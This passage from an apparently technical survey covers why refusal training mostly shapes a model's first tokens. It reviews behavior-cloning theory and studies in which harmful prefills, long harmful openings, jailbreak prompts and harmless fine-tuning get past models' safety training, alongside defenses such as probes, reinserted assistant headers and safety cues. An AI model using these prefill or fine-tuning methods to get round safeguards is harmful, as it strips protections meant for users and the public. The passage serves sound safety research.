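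Log loss has an advantage in fewer cases than this comparison suggests. If all the policies are deterministic and the learner reproduces every action in the training data, counting mistakes gives the same guarantee. The two differ when training stops short of the optimum. A learner that still gets a fraction ε′ of the training steps wrong can lose RHε′, while one whose total log loss per response is within ε′ of the minimum loses only about Rε′ more. But in the log-loss case, ε′ covers the whole response. A model whose loss is 0.001 per token above the minimum is 2 units above it over 2,000 tokens, and the guarantee then no longer rules anything out. Developers usually look at loss per token, where a gap of 0.001 seems negligible.

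Log loss also suits experts who vary their wording. A refusal can open in dozens of acceptable ways, and counting each mismatch as a mistake would penalize "Sorry" whenever the expert wrote "I can't".

The general bound is weaker for such experts. The error shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and if reward accrues at every step, the learner may need a number of demonstrations proportional to H². The 1/√n term depends on how much the expert's total reward varies. If the expert is always safe, the safety score is constant however much the wording varies, so this term vanishes for safety. It would matter for an expert who is occasionally unsafe.

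### Tests on control tasks and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training a neural network to imitate an expert network of the same design, so perfect imitation was possible. They scaled rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same at every length, and measured how far the imitator's total fell below it.

In Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure has to walk, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps made little difference to the imitator's shortfall. In the Atari game *Beamrider*, the imitator did slightly better with longer runs, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data. In a driving task where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, performance fell slightly as runs got longer.

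The task closest to language modeling gave the least favorable result. A small transformer received a sequence of opening and closing brackets of three kinds and had to complete it correctly in exactly H symbols. With the number of demonstrations fixed, its shortfall grew with H. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which has to track more open brackets in longer tasks and so needs a more complex policy, enlarging Π. They measured complexity roughly, by multiplying the norms of the expert's weight matrices. The product rose steeply with H for the brackets but only mildly for the car.

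This explanation fits the theory but makes it less reassuring. A long answer to a borderline request may well resemble the bracket task, since the model must track what it has already revealed and what the next detail would add. If so, safe behavior is harder to learn over 5,000 tokens than over 50, and the "length-free" bound gets worse with length because |Π| grows.

The experiments also give little evidence that log loss works better than other objectives. In the two tasks where Foster and colleagues compared it with squared error, imitators trained with either loss did about equally well.

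### The limits of DAgger's advantage

If behavior cloning already achieves linear growth, DAgger has less room to improve on it. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which an expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of 1. Even a learner that can query the expert during its own runs loses at least on the order of H/n. So for policies that share parameters across steps, no interactive method can beat log-loss behavior cloning in general, even when recovery is easy. When policies don't share parameters across steps, DAgger still helps because its bound replaces R with the recoverability u.

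The result compares worst cases over all problems, assumes that the expert's policy is in Π, and concerns only the effect of length. DAgger can help for other reasons. In one two-step construction, the expert's first move is very complicated and the second is simple. Behavior cloning has to learn the first move, which may take thousands of demonstrations. DAgger can get the first move wrong and still learn the simple correction, and the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on how complicated the first move is.

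Safety training may resemble this construction. A cleverly disguised request can be hard to recognize as harmful at the first token, but it is much easier to recognize once the answer has started to list quantities and reaction temperatures. A model that learns to stop at that point needs a simpler rule than one that must decide at the start, although it may already have revealed some harmful details.

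DAgger also did better than behavior cloning in the racing-game and programming-agent experiments described earlier. That is consistent with the theory if the learners in those experiments could not represent the expert exactly, or if training left some error.

### When no available model matches the expert

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that Π contains the expert. The assumption fails, for example, when developers train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one. Let ε² be the squared Hellinger distance between the expert and the best policy in Π (this ε is not the earlier error rate). For some problems, no matter how much data is used, next-token training returns a policy whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is at least of order ε²H, up to a constant ceiling.

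A constructed example shows how error can depend on output length. The expert answers each prompt with one fixed response of H tokens, and training chooses between two models.

- Model A copies the expert perfectly on 99.5% of prompts. On the other 0.5%, it gives each correct token a probability of only 50%.
- Model B is perfect on that 0.5%. On all other prompts it gives the correct first token a probability of only 10%, and continues perfectly if it gets that token right.

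A is clearly better, since it goes wrong on at most 0.5% of prompts and B goes wrong on about 90%. B's average extra log loss is 0.995 × log 10, or about 2.3, for responses of any length. A's is 0.005 × H × log 2 for responses of H tokens, which is 0.35 for 100 tokens and 3.5 for 1,000. Next-token training therefore favors B once responses are longer than about 660 tokens. The loss counts every token of A's rare bad responses, even though each of those responses had already gone wrong after the first few tokens.

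In this example, length does harm because the training objective evaluates the two models wrongly, not because one slip leads to another. Error growth with H is usually called "error amplification". That term covers both this effect and compounding, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the damage with an approximation factor C, defined by

D²(P̂, P*) ≤ C × ε² + (a term that vanishes as n grows).

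With C = 1, training would eventually do as well as the best policy in Π. For next-token log loss, C is at least of order H in some well-behaved problems. It can be infinite if a policy gives zero probability to a token that the expert uses, because a single such token makes the loss infinite. Two modifications together bring C down to roughly H. The first is to split the data, train a model on each part and then choose among the results, which makes the guarantee more reliable. The second is to mix the expert's own token probabilities into the loss, which removes the infinite cases but requires access to those probabilities.

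The data contain enough information to do much better. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator (this ρ is unrelated to return probability) achieves a constant C. It compares each pair of candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they give to whole responses, and it caps the influence of any one response. In the example, A's rare disasters would count only once each. But searching over all pairs is impractical for large models.

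Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a better token-by-token objective cannot always avoid the factor H. Any method that fixes the policy for each step in order, using only what the expert does up to that step, has C of order H on some problem. This includes the interactive method, mentioned earlier, that trains a separate policy for every step. However, the proof uses policies without shared parameters, unlike a transformer, and the best policy in its example has a squared distance of only 2^(−H) from the expert, which for H = 100 is negligible even when multiplied by 100. The proof is therefore weak evidence about practice. The ε²H result for ordinary log loss is more relevant because it also holds for errors of realistic size.

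How much of this applies to refusal training depends on how the misfit is distributed. Log loss works well if the model is slightly wrong everywhere. Foster and colleagues show that their guarantee, which doesn't depend on output length, still holds when the misfit is small in a stricter measure, the χ²-divergence. This measure becomes enormous if a model gives tiny probabilities to things the expert does, and it is very large for Model A. The worrying case is a model that fits nearly all the training data but is badly wrong, for many tokens, on the small remainder.

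### The hardness result and the refuted hypothesis

Rohatgi and colleagues show a limit on how far any fast algorithm, whatever its design, can reduce C below H for autoregressive linear models, which compute each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features. Under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor as small as exp((log H)^(1−c)) for any fixed c > 0 when there are at least as many features as steps. This quantity grows more slowly than any power of H, so the result does not rule out a factor such as √H. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they also give an algorithm that learns the sequence in blocks of K tokens and reduces the factor to about H/K, though the computation required rises steeply with K.

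The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, each example consists of n random bits and a label. The label records whether the number of 1s in a fixed, secret subset of the positions is odd or even, but it is sometimes wrong. Specifically, the proof assumes that telling these labels from coin flips takes time 2^(n^(1−o(1))), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. It then spreads one noisy label over the H tokens of a response. Each token is almost a fair coin flip, but together they reveal the label, so a learner that copied the responses well enough could solve the parity problem.

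Many hardness results in computer science relied on a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found, and OpenAI refuted it independently.

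The refutation does not affect the result of Rohatgi and colleagues, because their proof uses the parity assumption, not the hypothesis about 3-SAT. Someone could try to refute the parity assumption by translating parity problems into 3-SAT and running the new algorithms on them. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of these algorithms as 2^O(n log log n/√log n). Even with a translation that needed only about n variables, this would be slower than the 2^O(n/log n) algorithm for noisy parity that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003. Both running times are compatible with the parity assumption.

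The assumption is unproved, and a new algorithm could refute it too. A much weaker version, with hardness only a little above 2^√n, would still rule out a constant C for fast algorithms. None of this applies when the learner can see the expert's token probabilities, as a company can when it trains a small model to copy its own larger one.

### Why steering differs from writing

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions Are Continuous*, proved that imitation can go much worse for robots and vehicles, where a learner's error can be exponentially larger in use than on the expert's data. This holds even if the physical system damps small disturbances by itself and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The result applies to any method that learns only from expert data and produces a smooth, deterministic policy that reacts to the current state.

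Tokens differ from continuous actions, such as steering angles, because a learner can match them exactly. If the expert's next token is "not" and the model writes "not", the error is zero and the model is in the same state as the expert. A learner's steering angle is never exactly right, so it leaves the expert's path slightly at the first step. The demonstrations don't show how to react there, and a wrong reaction can widen the gap. An initial error of 0.001 that grows by 5% per step reaches 0.13 after 100 steps and 17 after 200.

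This too is a worst case. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its imitator did not get noticeably worse up to 500 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues found exceptions, including policies that commit to several actions at a time and expert data spread widely enough around the usual path. So exponential growth in robotics is not evidence for exponential growth in text, though in both robotics and text the problem starts in states that the demonstrations leave out.

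### Prefixes that training never showed

The length-free bound compares two distributions over prompts and responses, with the prompts drawn as they were in training. It therefore covers average behavior on training-like prompts and is weaker for rarer kinds of prompt. If a kind of prompt makes up a share p of the training distribution, the model's chance of an unsafe completion on it is at most D²/p. With the earlier bound of 0.37%, this limit is 3.7% for a kind that makes up a tenth of the prompts. For a kind that makes up one in a thousand, the formula gives more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. It also gives no guarantee for a new style of attack, which has a share of zero.

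The same limit applies to prefixes within a response. If the expert never begins a harmful answer, the bound makes it unlikely that the model will begin one by itself. The bound does not constrain what the model does if it begins one anyway, or if an attacker writes the opening as a prefill. Two models could respond to every training prompt exactly as the expert would, so that D² is zero for both, and still differ after a harmful opening, with one stopping and refusing while the other completes the instructions. Their return probabilities ρ could be 1 and 0, and we could not distinguish them using any number of expert responses, because both models give those responses the same probability.

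Developers can extend the guarantee to such prefixes by including them in training prompts, each followed by a safe continuation. Substituting the bound on D² into D²/p gives 2 log(|Π|/δ)/(np), where np is the expected number of training examples that contain such a prefix. A million ordinary refusals therefore do not strengthen the guarantee for a harmful opening that appears in none of them.

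## Why refusal training mostly changes the first tokens

Behavior-cloning theory does not specify what a model does after a harmful opening that its training data never contained. Qi and colleagues found that safety training had changed behavior very little in such cases. They compared aligned models, which have had safety training, with their base models, which had learned only to predict text. The models differed mainly in the first few tokens of a response. They called this shallow safety alignment. Later work offers several explanations, and the right remedy depends on which is correct.

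### Comparing aligned and base models token by token

Qi and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each alongside its aligned version. They took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and obtained harmful answers from a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo with disabled safeguards. At each token of each answer, they gave the aligned model and the base model the same prefix and compared their next-token probabilities. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

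D = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) ),

where v runs over the vocabulary, P is the aligned model's distribution and Q is the base model's. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and large if the aligned model favors tokens that the base model considers unlikely. For example, if the aligned model begins with a refusal word 96% of the time and the base model 30% of the time, D is about 1.0 (counting all other words as one alternative).

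In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Since the prefixes came from harmful answers, low divergence at a later token means the aligned model continues harmful text much as its base model would. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar pattern in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at later ones.

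The aligned Llama model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues therefore tested how base models continue from such openings. Without a prefilled opening, the base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the instructions. Starting the response with "I apologize" lowered both rates to about 14%, and starting it with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered them to 2.1% and 1.0%.

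The base models could do this without safety training because, in ordinary text, people who start by refusing rarely go on to comply. A shortcut for safety training is therefore to make refusal openings much more probable and leave everything else unchanged. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0 but the rest of the answer has probability 1 given that token. The complete answer has probability 0, so an ordinary test would find nothing wrong, even though the return probability ρ is also 0.

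Further experiments suggest that the opening tokens produce much of the safe behavior. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six training steps, and the model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the probabilities for the first five tokens close to the aligned model's and constrained later tokens only weakly. The final share of harmful responses was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

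### What the divergence can't show

A model may be able to recover from a harmful opening even if its divergence from the base model is low at later tokens. Suppose that, after such an opening, the base model has a 0.01% chance of starting a refusal at each token and the aligned model has a 5% chance. If they otherwise behave alike, the divergence is only 0.26 per token, about half of the value that Bach and colleagues measured at later tokens. Yet the aligned model would start a refusal within 100 tokens more than 99% of the time.

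High divergence does not prove recovery either. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens to which the base model gave higher probability than the aligned model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Safety training usually happens alongside training in style and helpfulness, and that other training could account for much of the difference.

Some of the difference does seem to concern safety. Bach and colleagues changed how an aligned Llama model chose its tokens, penalizing each token in proportion to how much more the base model favored it. This exaggerates whatever training had changed. With the penalty, harmful openings of four tokens led to a harmful response 0.2% of the time, down from 47.5%. If the remaining difference were only in formatting, exaggerating it should not have had this effect. But four tokens is a very short opening, so the experiment gives little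 information about what remains after a hundred tokens.

The shape of the curve also depends on the training method. In reasoning models, *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that divergence is low or falls steadily after two earlier kinds of safety training, but stays higher after its own. So shallow alignment is avoidable in models that write one token at a time. Determining whether a model with persistently higher divergence also returns to safety more often requires measuring ρ directly.

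### The gradient argument

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute shallow alignment to what they call autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to keep extending a text in the direction it has already taken. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of responses if, for any ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the model gives every next token in the response a probability above 1 − ε. They assume that the base model has this property on both refusals and harmful answers.

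Training adjusts a model's parameters using the gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The argument that late tokens contribute little to the gradient has four steps.

1. A model first computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for each token i in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If one token already has a probability above 1 − ε, small changes in the logits hardly affect the probabilities. The matrix of all the derivatives ∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ has a norm below √(2ε).
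2. The parameters affect the probabilities only through the logits. If their effect on the logits is at most C, their effect on the probabilities is below C√(2ε).
3. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. Each late token therefore contributes less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the gradient in supervised fine-tuning. DPO has terms of the same form, for the chosen refusal and for the rejected harmful answer.
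4. A small training step leaves the late probabilities almost unchanged. They are still close to 1 at the next step, so the argument applies again with a slightly larger ε.

Training would then mostly change the tokens before t_c. The model's existing tendency to continue a harmful answer would remain, because nothing in training strongly discourages it. Lyu and colleagues also found that harmful text later in a refusal can redirect the response toward compliance, so a response that starts safely can still become unsafe.

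A two-token vocabulary makes the derivatives easy to calculate. If the token in the training response has probability p, raising its logit increases p at a rate of p(1 − p). Gradient descent on the loss, −log p, raises that logit in proportion to 1 − p.

| Probability p of the training token | Sensitivity of the probability, p(1 − p) | Push from the loss, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
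| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

A token with probability 0.99 produces one-fiftieth of the gradient on its logit that a token at 0.5 does, and about one-hundredth of what an unlikely opening token at 0.01 does. The argument clearly works for each token separately when the tokens are nearly certain.

### Testing it against measured probabilities

Real base models are much less certain than the theorem assumes. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to successive tokens in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues describe this as support for a "soft" version of their assumption, because an ordinary sentence can continue in many equivalent ways, which makes 0.5 high for one exact token.

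But the proof does not carry over to the soft version. With ε = 0.5, the bound √(2ε) in the first step equals 1, so every softmax already satisfies it. In the two-token example, the model is most sensitive to a change in its logits when the probability is 0.5.

The number of late tokens also matters. One example refusal that Qi and colleagues give is 325 tokens long. If the base model gives each of the first five tokens in a refusal of that length a probability of 0.01, the pushes on them, each equal to one minus the token's probability, add up to about 5. If the other 320 tokens each have a probability of 0.99, their pushes add up to 3.2. If they each have a probability of 0.5, the total is 160, and the late tokens should dominate training.

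But that total is misleading because many of the pushes cancel. Suppose half of the training refusals continue "I can't" with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model gives each word a probability of 0.5. The refusals with "help" push its logit up by 0.5, the refusals with "assist" push it down by 0.5, and the average is zero. In general, the average push on a word after a given prefix is the fraction of training examples with that prefix that continue with the word, minus the probability the model already gives it.

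So the argument still holds in a different form. A model learns little from late tokens if it already predicts the right mix of continuations, even if it isn't certain of any one of them. We can't determine from the measured probabilities whether this condition holds. If the refusals always used the same word and the base model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the training updates would not cancel out, and training would push the probability toward 1. This is a real possibility because a single aligned model wrote all the refusals that Lyu and colleagues measured, and its wording is probably more uniform than the text a base model learned from.

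The theorem extends to many training steps only if the learning rate shrinks as the number of steps grows, which keeps the parameters' total movement under a fixed limit. The proof assumes that training succeeds on the opening tokens, so it doesn't show that a change small enough to leave the late tokens alone is large enough to teach the model to refuse. The theorem is best read as describing the start of training.

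The fine-tuning experiment by Qi and colleagues provides more direct evidence, though it trained the model in the opposite direction. When they trained an aligned model on harmful answers, the loss and the gradient were much larger at the first few tokens. This shows that training signals can be very uneven across a response even without near-certainty. A similar measurement during the original refusal training would test the explanation better than the theorem does.

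### When the opening already settles the outcome

Reinforcement learning also concentrates on early tokens for a reason that doesn't depend on the base model's certainty. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that lowers the expected harm of complete responses while keeping the model close to its base version. Young proves that a token position contributes to the gradient only to the extent that the choice of token there affects the expected harm of the complete response, given the tokens before it. If the first k tokens determine whether the response is harmful, every later position contributes exactly zero. Young calls k the harm horizon and concludes that more data or longer training with the same objective would not make alignment deeper.

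A toy model with two decisions illustrates why refusal training mostly changes the first tokens. Let q be the chance that the model opens harmfully and r the chance that it then returns to safety. The expected harm is q(1 − r). Its gradient with respect to the logit behind each decision has size q(1 − q)(1 − r) for the opening and qr(1 − r) for the return, so the opening receives (1 − q)/r times as much training signal. With q = 50% and r = 1%, this ratio is 50. As training reduces q, the signal for returning also shrinks, to about 0.00001 when q = 0.1% and r is still 1%.

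The signal for returning is exactly zero only if the model never opens harmfully, never returns or always returns. In practice it may be very small instead, so Young's result is less absolute than it sounds. The result also applies only when the outcome is settled early. In the car-theft example, the response begins with legitimate advice and becomes harmful in a later sentence. Different tokens in that sentence lead to different amounts of harm, so reinforcement learning would train the model on those tokens, provided the judge detects the harm.

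Other evidence also suggests that the point where the model decides whether to comply matters more than the position itself. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. The divergence caused by this training peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. Inserting a decision to refuse produced a safe reply every time, even before this training, much as refusal openings did with Qi and colleagues' base models.

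The signal in preference data may be concentrated in early tokens. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that models trained on only the first half or less of each response did as well as models trained on complete responses, and sometimes better. That result concerns preferences in general, and the effect could well be stronger for refusals, since the first few words usually reveal which response is the refusal.

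### Weak gradients or missing examples

Imitation-learning theory suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the training data, as described earlier, has no examples of how to recover from a partly harmful prefix. If this is right, the size of the gradient on late tokens doesn't matter. The late tokens of an ordinary refusal all follow the beginning of a refusal, so they can only teach the model to continue refusing, however strongly it learns from them.

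DPO complicates this explanation a little, because its rejected answers do contain harmful prefixes. Training lowers the probability of the next harmful token after such a prefix, but the data don't show what the model should write instead, so it may avoid one harmful sentence and write another.

Existing results mostly fit both explanations. Lyu and colleagues trained an aligned Llama model further on ordinary refusals, and harmful openings of 25 tokens still succeeded about 75% of the time. That could be because the refusals' late tokens provided too little gradient or because none of them followed harmful text. Developers can also train on refusals that begin after a harmful opening. These examples supply the missing prefixes, but they also produce a strong gradient because the model initially gives a refusal at that point a very low probability, so success with them doesn't show which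 explanation is right. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) doesn't settle the question either, because it gives extra weight to important refusal tokens partly in responses that have already turned harmful.

A better experiment would hold the size of the gradient constant and vary only the prefixes. Researchers could train two copies of the same base model on the same harmful requests. One copy would train on ordinary refusals, with extra weight on the late tokens. The other would train on refusals that start after a harmful opening, weighted so that the late tokens produce a gradient of the same size. If weak gradients are the main problem, both copies should become much better at returning to safe output. If missing examples are the problem, only the copy trained on harmful openings should improve.

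The second outcome seems more likely, because a model can learn to write a perfect refusal without learning to abandon a harmful answer. The researchers would need to measure the return probability after harmful openings as well as the divergence from the base model. Young also recommends both measurements, because all positions in a response share the same parameters, so training aimed at the opening can incidentally change token probabilities late in the response without making the model more likely to recover.

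## How often models return to safety after a harmful start

The return probability ρ is hard to observe in ordinary use because a well-trained model seldom begins a harmful answer. Researchers therefore start the response with a harmful prefill, let the model continue, and record how often it returns to safe behavior. These tests measure what happens after a deviation, not how often the model would deviate by itself. Most models from 2023 to 2025 continue the harmful text, even though a cue of a few tokens is often enough to make them stop.

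### Refusals after long harmful openings

Early prefill attacks used openings as short as "Sure, here is". Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested openings of up to 2,500 tokens in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful text that long, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests. It answered every request in four test sets, averaging more than 3,500 tokens per answer. For a test at depth d, the model under study received the first d tokens of one of these answers as a prefill and wrote 50 more. The response counted as a refusal if those 50 tokens contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

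Without a prefill, models including OpenAI's GPT-OSS refused almost every request in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. After a prefill of 25 tokens of harmful text, they refused fewer than 10%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often after short prefills, but its refusal rate was below 25% at 100 tokens and fell to between 0 and 15% with longer prefills.

At 500 tokens into a harmful answer, the released version of Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of the AdvBench requests, while a copy with extra training in breaking off harmful answers refused 58.1%. On the other three test sets, the released version refused 0 to 1.3% and the copy 47 to 61%. The extra training had placed refusals only within the first 100 tokens of harmful answers, so part of its effect carried over to five times that depth. But 50 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the copy's refusal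 rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

These rates give a rough estimate of ρ. If the chance of starting a refusal is the same at every token, a refusal rate F over 50 tokens implies

ρ = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/50).

| Model and depth | Refusals within 50 tokens | Implied ρ per token | Average wait for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 tokens | 0.4% | 0.008% | about 12,500 tokens |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 100 tokens | under 25% | under 0.6% | over 170 tokens |
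| Gemma-2-9B with recovery training, 500 tokens | 58.1% | 1.7% | about 58 tokens |

Even the last value is only about a third of the 5% used in the two-state chain.

The formula also assumes that ρ is the same for every request, which is doubtful. The recovery-trained Gemma might instead refuse 58.1% of the requests almost at once and continue the other 42% of the harmful answers to the end. Both possibilities fit the data, but a longer test would distinguish them. Over 200 tokens, the model would refuse about 97% of the requests if ρ is constant, but still 58.1% if it refuses either early or never.

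### Continuing another model's reasoning

A model that reasons before answering has more time to correct a bad start. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models do correct one. They took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning about a harmful request and made another model continue from there to a final answer, which GPT-4o judged as safe or unsafe. The requests were the 313 in StrongREJECT, and the openings came from the least safe and the safest of five models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of safe answers. The last row is for a model that is not one of those five.

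| Model | No prefill | Opening by the 1.5B model | Opening by the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

Peng and colleagues summarize these results as a 36.4% fall in safety after the unsafe model's openings and a 91.7% rise after the safer model's. Both figures are averages of relative changes, and the second is large mainly because the smallest model started at only 14%. The distilled models that received another model's opening lost an average of 21 percentage points after the unsafe model's openings and gained an average of 20 after the safer model's.

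In the two control cells, the 1.5B and 32B models continued from their own openings. Their scores changed by no more than about 2 points, so restarting a model mid-reasoning has little effect by itself. The unsafe openings lowered the 32B model's score the most, by 37 points, leaving it below the 8B and 14B models. A good score on ordinary harmful requests therefore does not reliably predict how well a model recovers.

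Qwen3-4B did worse even with openings from the 32B model, the safest of the distilled group. The 32B model is still less safe than Qwen3-4B, so the drop fits the idea that a model takes on the quality of the reasoning it continues. The unfamiliarity of the text may also have contributed to the drop. Openings from an unrelated model as safe as Qwen3-4B would have helped separate these explanations.

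The same thing happens outside safety. On a set of math problems, the 32B model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it continued the smallest model's reasoning, and the smallest model's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.2% when it continued the 32B model's. Openings by Qwen3-4B, which over-refuses more, lowered the 32B model's rate of helpful answers to harmless requests from 97.2% to 88.0%. These models tend to finish the line of thought they are given, whether it is reckless, mistaken or too cautious, so the failure to return to safety is probably not a weakness specific to safety training.

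None of the scores in the table measures ρ directly. The 1.5B model's own answers are safe 14% of the time, and 200 words of reasoning may only restate the request, so some of its openings were probably harmless. Including harmless openings also makes the test more realistic than one with hundreds of tokens of explicit instructions. Peng and colleagues attribute the failures to reinforcement learning that rewards good final answers but rarely starts from flawed reasoning, and they propose training on flawed openings.

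### Recognizing harm without stopping

A model might continue a harmful answer because, partway through, it no longer detects that the text is harmful. Zhang and colleagues investigated this using the assistant header, the few special tokens that chat software places between the user's message and the model's reply. They expected information about harm to be concentrated at the header because, in ordinary refusal training, the refusal comes directly after it.

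The researchers reinserted the header every 25 tokens in a response, up to token 500, and recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes internally for a token. A linear probe, which is a classifier based on a weighted sum of those numbers, then classified responses as harmful or harmless. It was correct more than 99.5% of the time on text not seen in training, across several model families. Probes on the last token of the response itself were clearly less accurate.

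That accuracy may overstate how well the models recognize harm. According to the paper's appendix, the fine-tuned GPT model wrote all of the harmful responses, while the harmless ones came from two public collections, so the probe could have learned partly to recognize the GPT model's writing. The same GPT model wrote the openings for the prefill tests, in which the probe flagged at least 99.7% of cases for Gemma at 500 tokens.

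This objection applies less to results on jailbreak prompts, which attackers write to get past a model's refusal training, because the attacked model writes the harmful text itself. Four kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Gemma on AdvBench 76.5% of the time on average, but 2.0% of the time when the probe could stop the response. The probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

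After 500 steps of harmless fine-tuning, one of the jailbreak methods got past the probe between 38% and 50% of the time, depending on the setup. But the probe still caught more than 99% of the GPT-written openings at a depth of 100 tokens, even after 1,000 steps. We would expect this gap if the probe relied partly on the GPT model's style. The gap could also have arisen because the test counted every unflagged response as a successful attack, even if it was harmless.

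The header also changes what the model does, which can be measured without a probe. At regular intervals, software copies the response so far, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the response ends with it. Otherwise the software discards the copy and the original response continues. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma refused 90.8% of the AdvBench requests this way, compared with 0.4% without the header. The method needs no training. The researchers could reach Claude Sonnet 4 only through Anthropic's interface, so they approximated the header by adding another assistant message that contained just the word "assistant". Claude's refusal rate rose to at least 90% at every depth they tested.

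The model may be refusing the user's harmful request, which is still in the prefix, rather than judging its own text. A new header puts the model back at the start of a reply, where refusal training works best. If it is only refusing the request, the header should help less when a jailbreak prompt disguises that request, and for some models it does. With header checks, the average success rate of the four jailbreaks on AdvBench fell from 72% to 7.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76.5% to 19.5% for Gemma, but only from 98% to 60% for Ministral-8B.

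Asking the model directly whether its previous response was harmful is a better test of whether it can judge the text. When asked, Gemma identified 95% to 99% of the 500-token openings as harmful, depending on the test set, but it also raised false alarms on 20.6% of XSTest.

In a small DeepSeek-distilled model, the header restored refusals less reliably, but the probe still flagged nearly all of the harmful openings. A model can therefore contain information about harm without refusing. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) similarly found that in models that run the same layers several times, harmfulness is readable before the internal pattern that produces refusals has formed. Most of these models seem able to tell that the text is harmful but lack a tendency to act on it mid-response.

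### Safe steps that sampling rarely finds

In all of these prefill tests, another model wrote the harmful opening. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, instead studied unsafe reasoning that models had produced themselves in response to jailbreak prompts. The models accept images as well as text. Partway through the reasoning, the researchers sampled up to 20 candidates for the next step and kept the one that a separate safety model rated highest. In three models, even the best of 20 scored below the threshold for a safe step. When the researchers first added the words "Wait, think safely", sampling two candidates was enough to find one that scored above it.

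Twenty samples can't show that ρ is close to zero. If the model continued safely from some prefix 5% of the time, all 20 samples would still be unsafe 36% of the time. Comparing samples with and without the cue is more informative, because the prefix is otherwise the same. The model can evidently produce a safe continuation, but gives it a low probability without the cue.

The wording of the cue mattered. "Wait, think again" left the scores below the threshold, so a prompt to reconsider had to mention safety to be enough. The assistant header works without mentioning safety, presumably because refusal training has linked refusals to that position.

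Ghosal and colleagues turned the cue into a defense called SafeThink. Its safety model scores each reasoning step, and when the score is too low, SafeThink inserts the cue and the reasoning model tries again. They tested it on Hades, a set of image-based attacks, and counted an attack as successful if any of three responses had harmful content in its reasoning or answer. For R1-Onevision, the attack success rate fell from 69.1% to 5.7%. Average accuracy on a test of mathematical reasoning with images, across the models they compared, was 63.5% both with and without SafeThink.

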